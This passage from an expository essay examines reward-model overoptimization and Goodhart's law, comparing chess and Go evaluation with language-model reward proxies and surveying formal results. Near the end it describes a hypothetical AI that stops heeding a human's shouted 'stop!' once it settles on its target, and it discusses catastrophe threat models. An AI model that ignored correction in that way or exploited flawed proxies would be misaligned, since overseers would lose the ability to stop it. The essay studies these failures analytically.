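The measured peaks fit this form very well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The gold standard was also a model in all of these experiments. A reward based on people's judgments might behave differently, and would include the judges' mistakes.

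The ratings of Jones's Hex programs levelled off at perfect play, whereas the gold score peaks and then falls. The shapes of the two curves can be compared, but their units can't.

Training on real game results explains only part of the difference, because chess programs usually also play better when they search longer with a frozen network. A chess search adds information about each move by examining what the opponent can do next. Choosing among more answers adds no information about any of them, and only creates more chances to select one that the proxy overrates.

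Developers can bring reward models closer to the game case by collecting new comparisons of the optimized model's current answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that in reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd · ln k to the gold score. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, and they didn't test this.

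### When optimizing a proxy does harm

This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Several formal results show when this happens and when it doesn't.

The most reassuring result assumes that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε about any available policy, or way of choosing actions, which is a strong assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that maximizing the proxy then loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy. If the best policy is truly worth 60 and ε is 3, its proxy score is at least 57. The policy with the highest proxy score must also score at least 57, so it is truly worth at least 54.

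A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose one option in 10,000 is worthless but looks perfect, and the proxy is exactly right about the rest, none of which looks perfect. The average error is then at most 0.01% of the scale, yet the best-looking of 10,000 random options is worthless 63% of the time. KataGo's network is likewise accurate on average, but in ring games ε is almost the whole scale, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

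Other results depend on how often very large errors occur. If the proxy is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. When the true value and the error have equal variances, an option that scores 4 above average has an expected true value 2 above average. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

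An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers independent errors with tails sufficiently heavier than those of the true value. Selecting hard enough then gains nothing on average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is closer to a winning chance:

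| Distribution of the error | Expected true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Power law, with a heavier tail | Rises, then falls |

As long as the proxy's error is independent of the true value, even the falling curve never drops below the average of a random choice. If the error depends on the true value, the curve can fall below that average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every true value, yet selecting by the proxy does unlimited harm because the largest errors occur where the true value is lowest.

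Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a cause that doesn't involve random errors at all. Suppose x and y measure how often an agent does two useful things, and x + y can't exceed 8. The true reward is x + 2y, and the proxy is 2x + y. An agent that starts at x = y = 1 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest goes through these stages:

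| | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaches the limit | 5 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Highest proxy | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

Both rewards rise at first. Once the agent reaches the limit, it can raise the proxy only by giving up some y to get more x, which lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested many small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real tasks.

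They also proved that an agent can avoid the fall by stopping once the proxy rises too slowly for the distance moved. In the example, this rule stops the agent at the limit with a true reward of 11 out of a possible 16. In the experiments, it always prevented the fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, which measures how much they disagree. If nobody can check the goal, this bound may be a guess.

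A proxy can also leave something out entirely. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, analyses an earlier model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which maximizing such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. Neth points out that this need not make things worse than they were at the start. Suppose happiness x and beauty y count equally, the proxy measures only happiness, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximizing the proxy ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than starting values of 3 and 3 but slightly better than 2 and 2. Maximizing the proxy is certain to do harm if the world already contains some of an omitted feature and losing all of it would leave the world worse than it is now, however much the measured features improved.

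One remedy Neth considers is to stop when things get worse, even if nobody can say by how much. Chess programmers can do this easily. A program whose evaluation counts only material will give up the king's safety for pawns, and its losses in test matches show that the evaluation is missing something.

### Do game evaluations meet these conditions?

None of these works reports how the errors of a chess or Go program are distributed, and the theorems about tails are hard to apply to games because the tail depends on the scale. An evaluation's error may be heavy-tailed when measured in centipawns, but not when measured as a winning chance, because it then can't exceed 100 percentage points. A minimax program chooses the same moves on either scale, so the tail alone can't determine whether searching harder is safe.

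The independence assumption clearly fails for KataGo, which makes some of its largest errors in positions where it is about to lose a ring. This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, but their model has no search that could discover the capture and no opponent who chooses half the moves. The result of Karwowski and colleagues concerns a gap between proxy and true reward, and a program trained only to win has no such gap during training. The gap appears when the program relies on a frozen network to choose its moves.

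### How far the argument extends

On a hopeful reading, the game case shows that a program can start without a good proxy. AlphaZero's first evaluations were meaningless, but the results of the games it played were enough to improve them. Many goals that nobody can check in advance also have later or partial results. People can compare a forecast with what happened, or run a repaired machine to see whether it works. Even a proxy that eventually fails can be useful before then, as the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve shows. Marklund and colleagues are far from optimistic, but they also prove that, under their assumptions, an agent with the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable outcomes.

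The skeptical reading starts from the gap between T and V. Learning and search bring U closer to T, which is nearly all that chess requires. If T is wrong, a better estimate of it doesn't help and can remove a safeguard. An example on Arbital describes an AI whose formal target defines human values by what human brains most want. While the AI is unsure what that is, it treats a shouted "stop!" as information. Once it works out that its target, as written, means giving everyone heroin, the shouting no longer gives it any new information about the target.

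Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends toward catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. Their conditions include a world so complex that specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information. The argument doesn't apply to chess, because the rules specify the true objective completely in a few pages. Establishing whether the real world meets the conditions is much harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a faulty proxy doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. One would also have to explain how the harm would occur and why the safeguards would fail to contain it.

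The game case is good evidence for the hopeful reading where the five premises hold, but it provides little evidence about goals for which nobody ever learns the true result. It also gives some support to the skeptics, because KataGo had exact rules and true results and still lost to a novice-level opponent in situations that its training games represented poorly.

Theorem proving is probably the closest case outside games. A proof checker gives a true result, allows only valid steps and detects when a proof is finished. The employee in the forum discussion guessed that most theorem provers would be safe even under heavy optimization. But someone has to write the formal statement of the theorem, and the checker can't verify that it matches what the mathematician meant.
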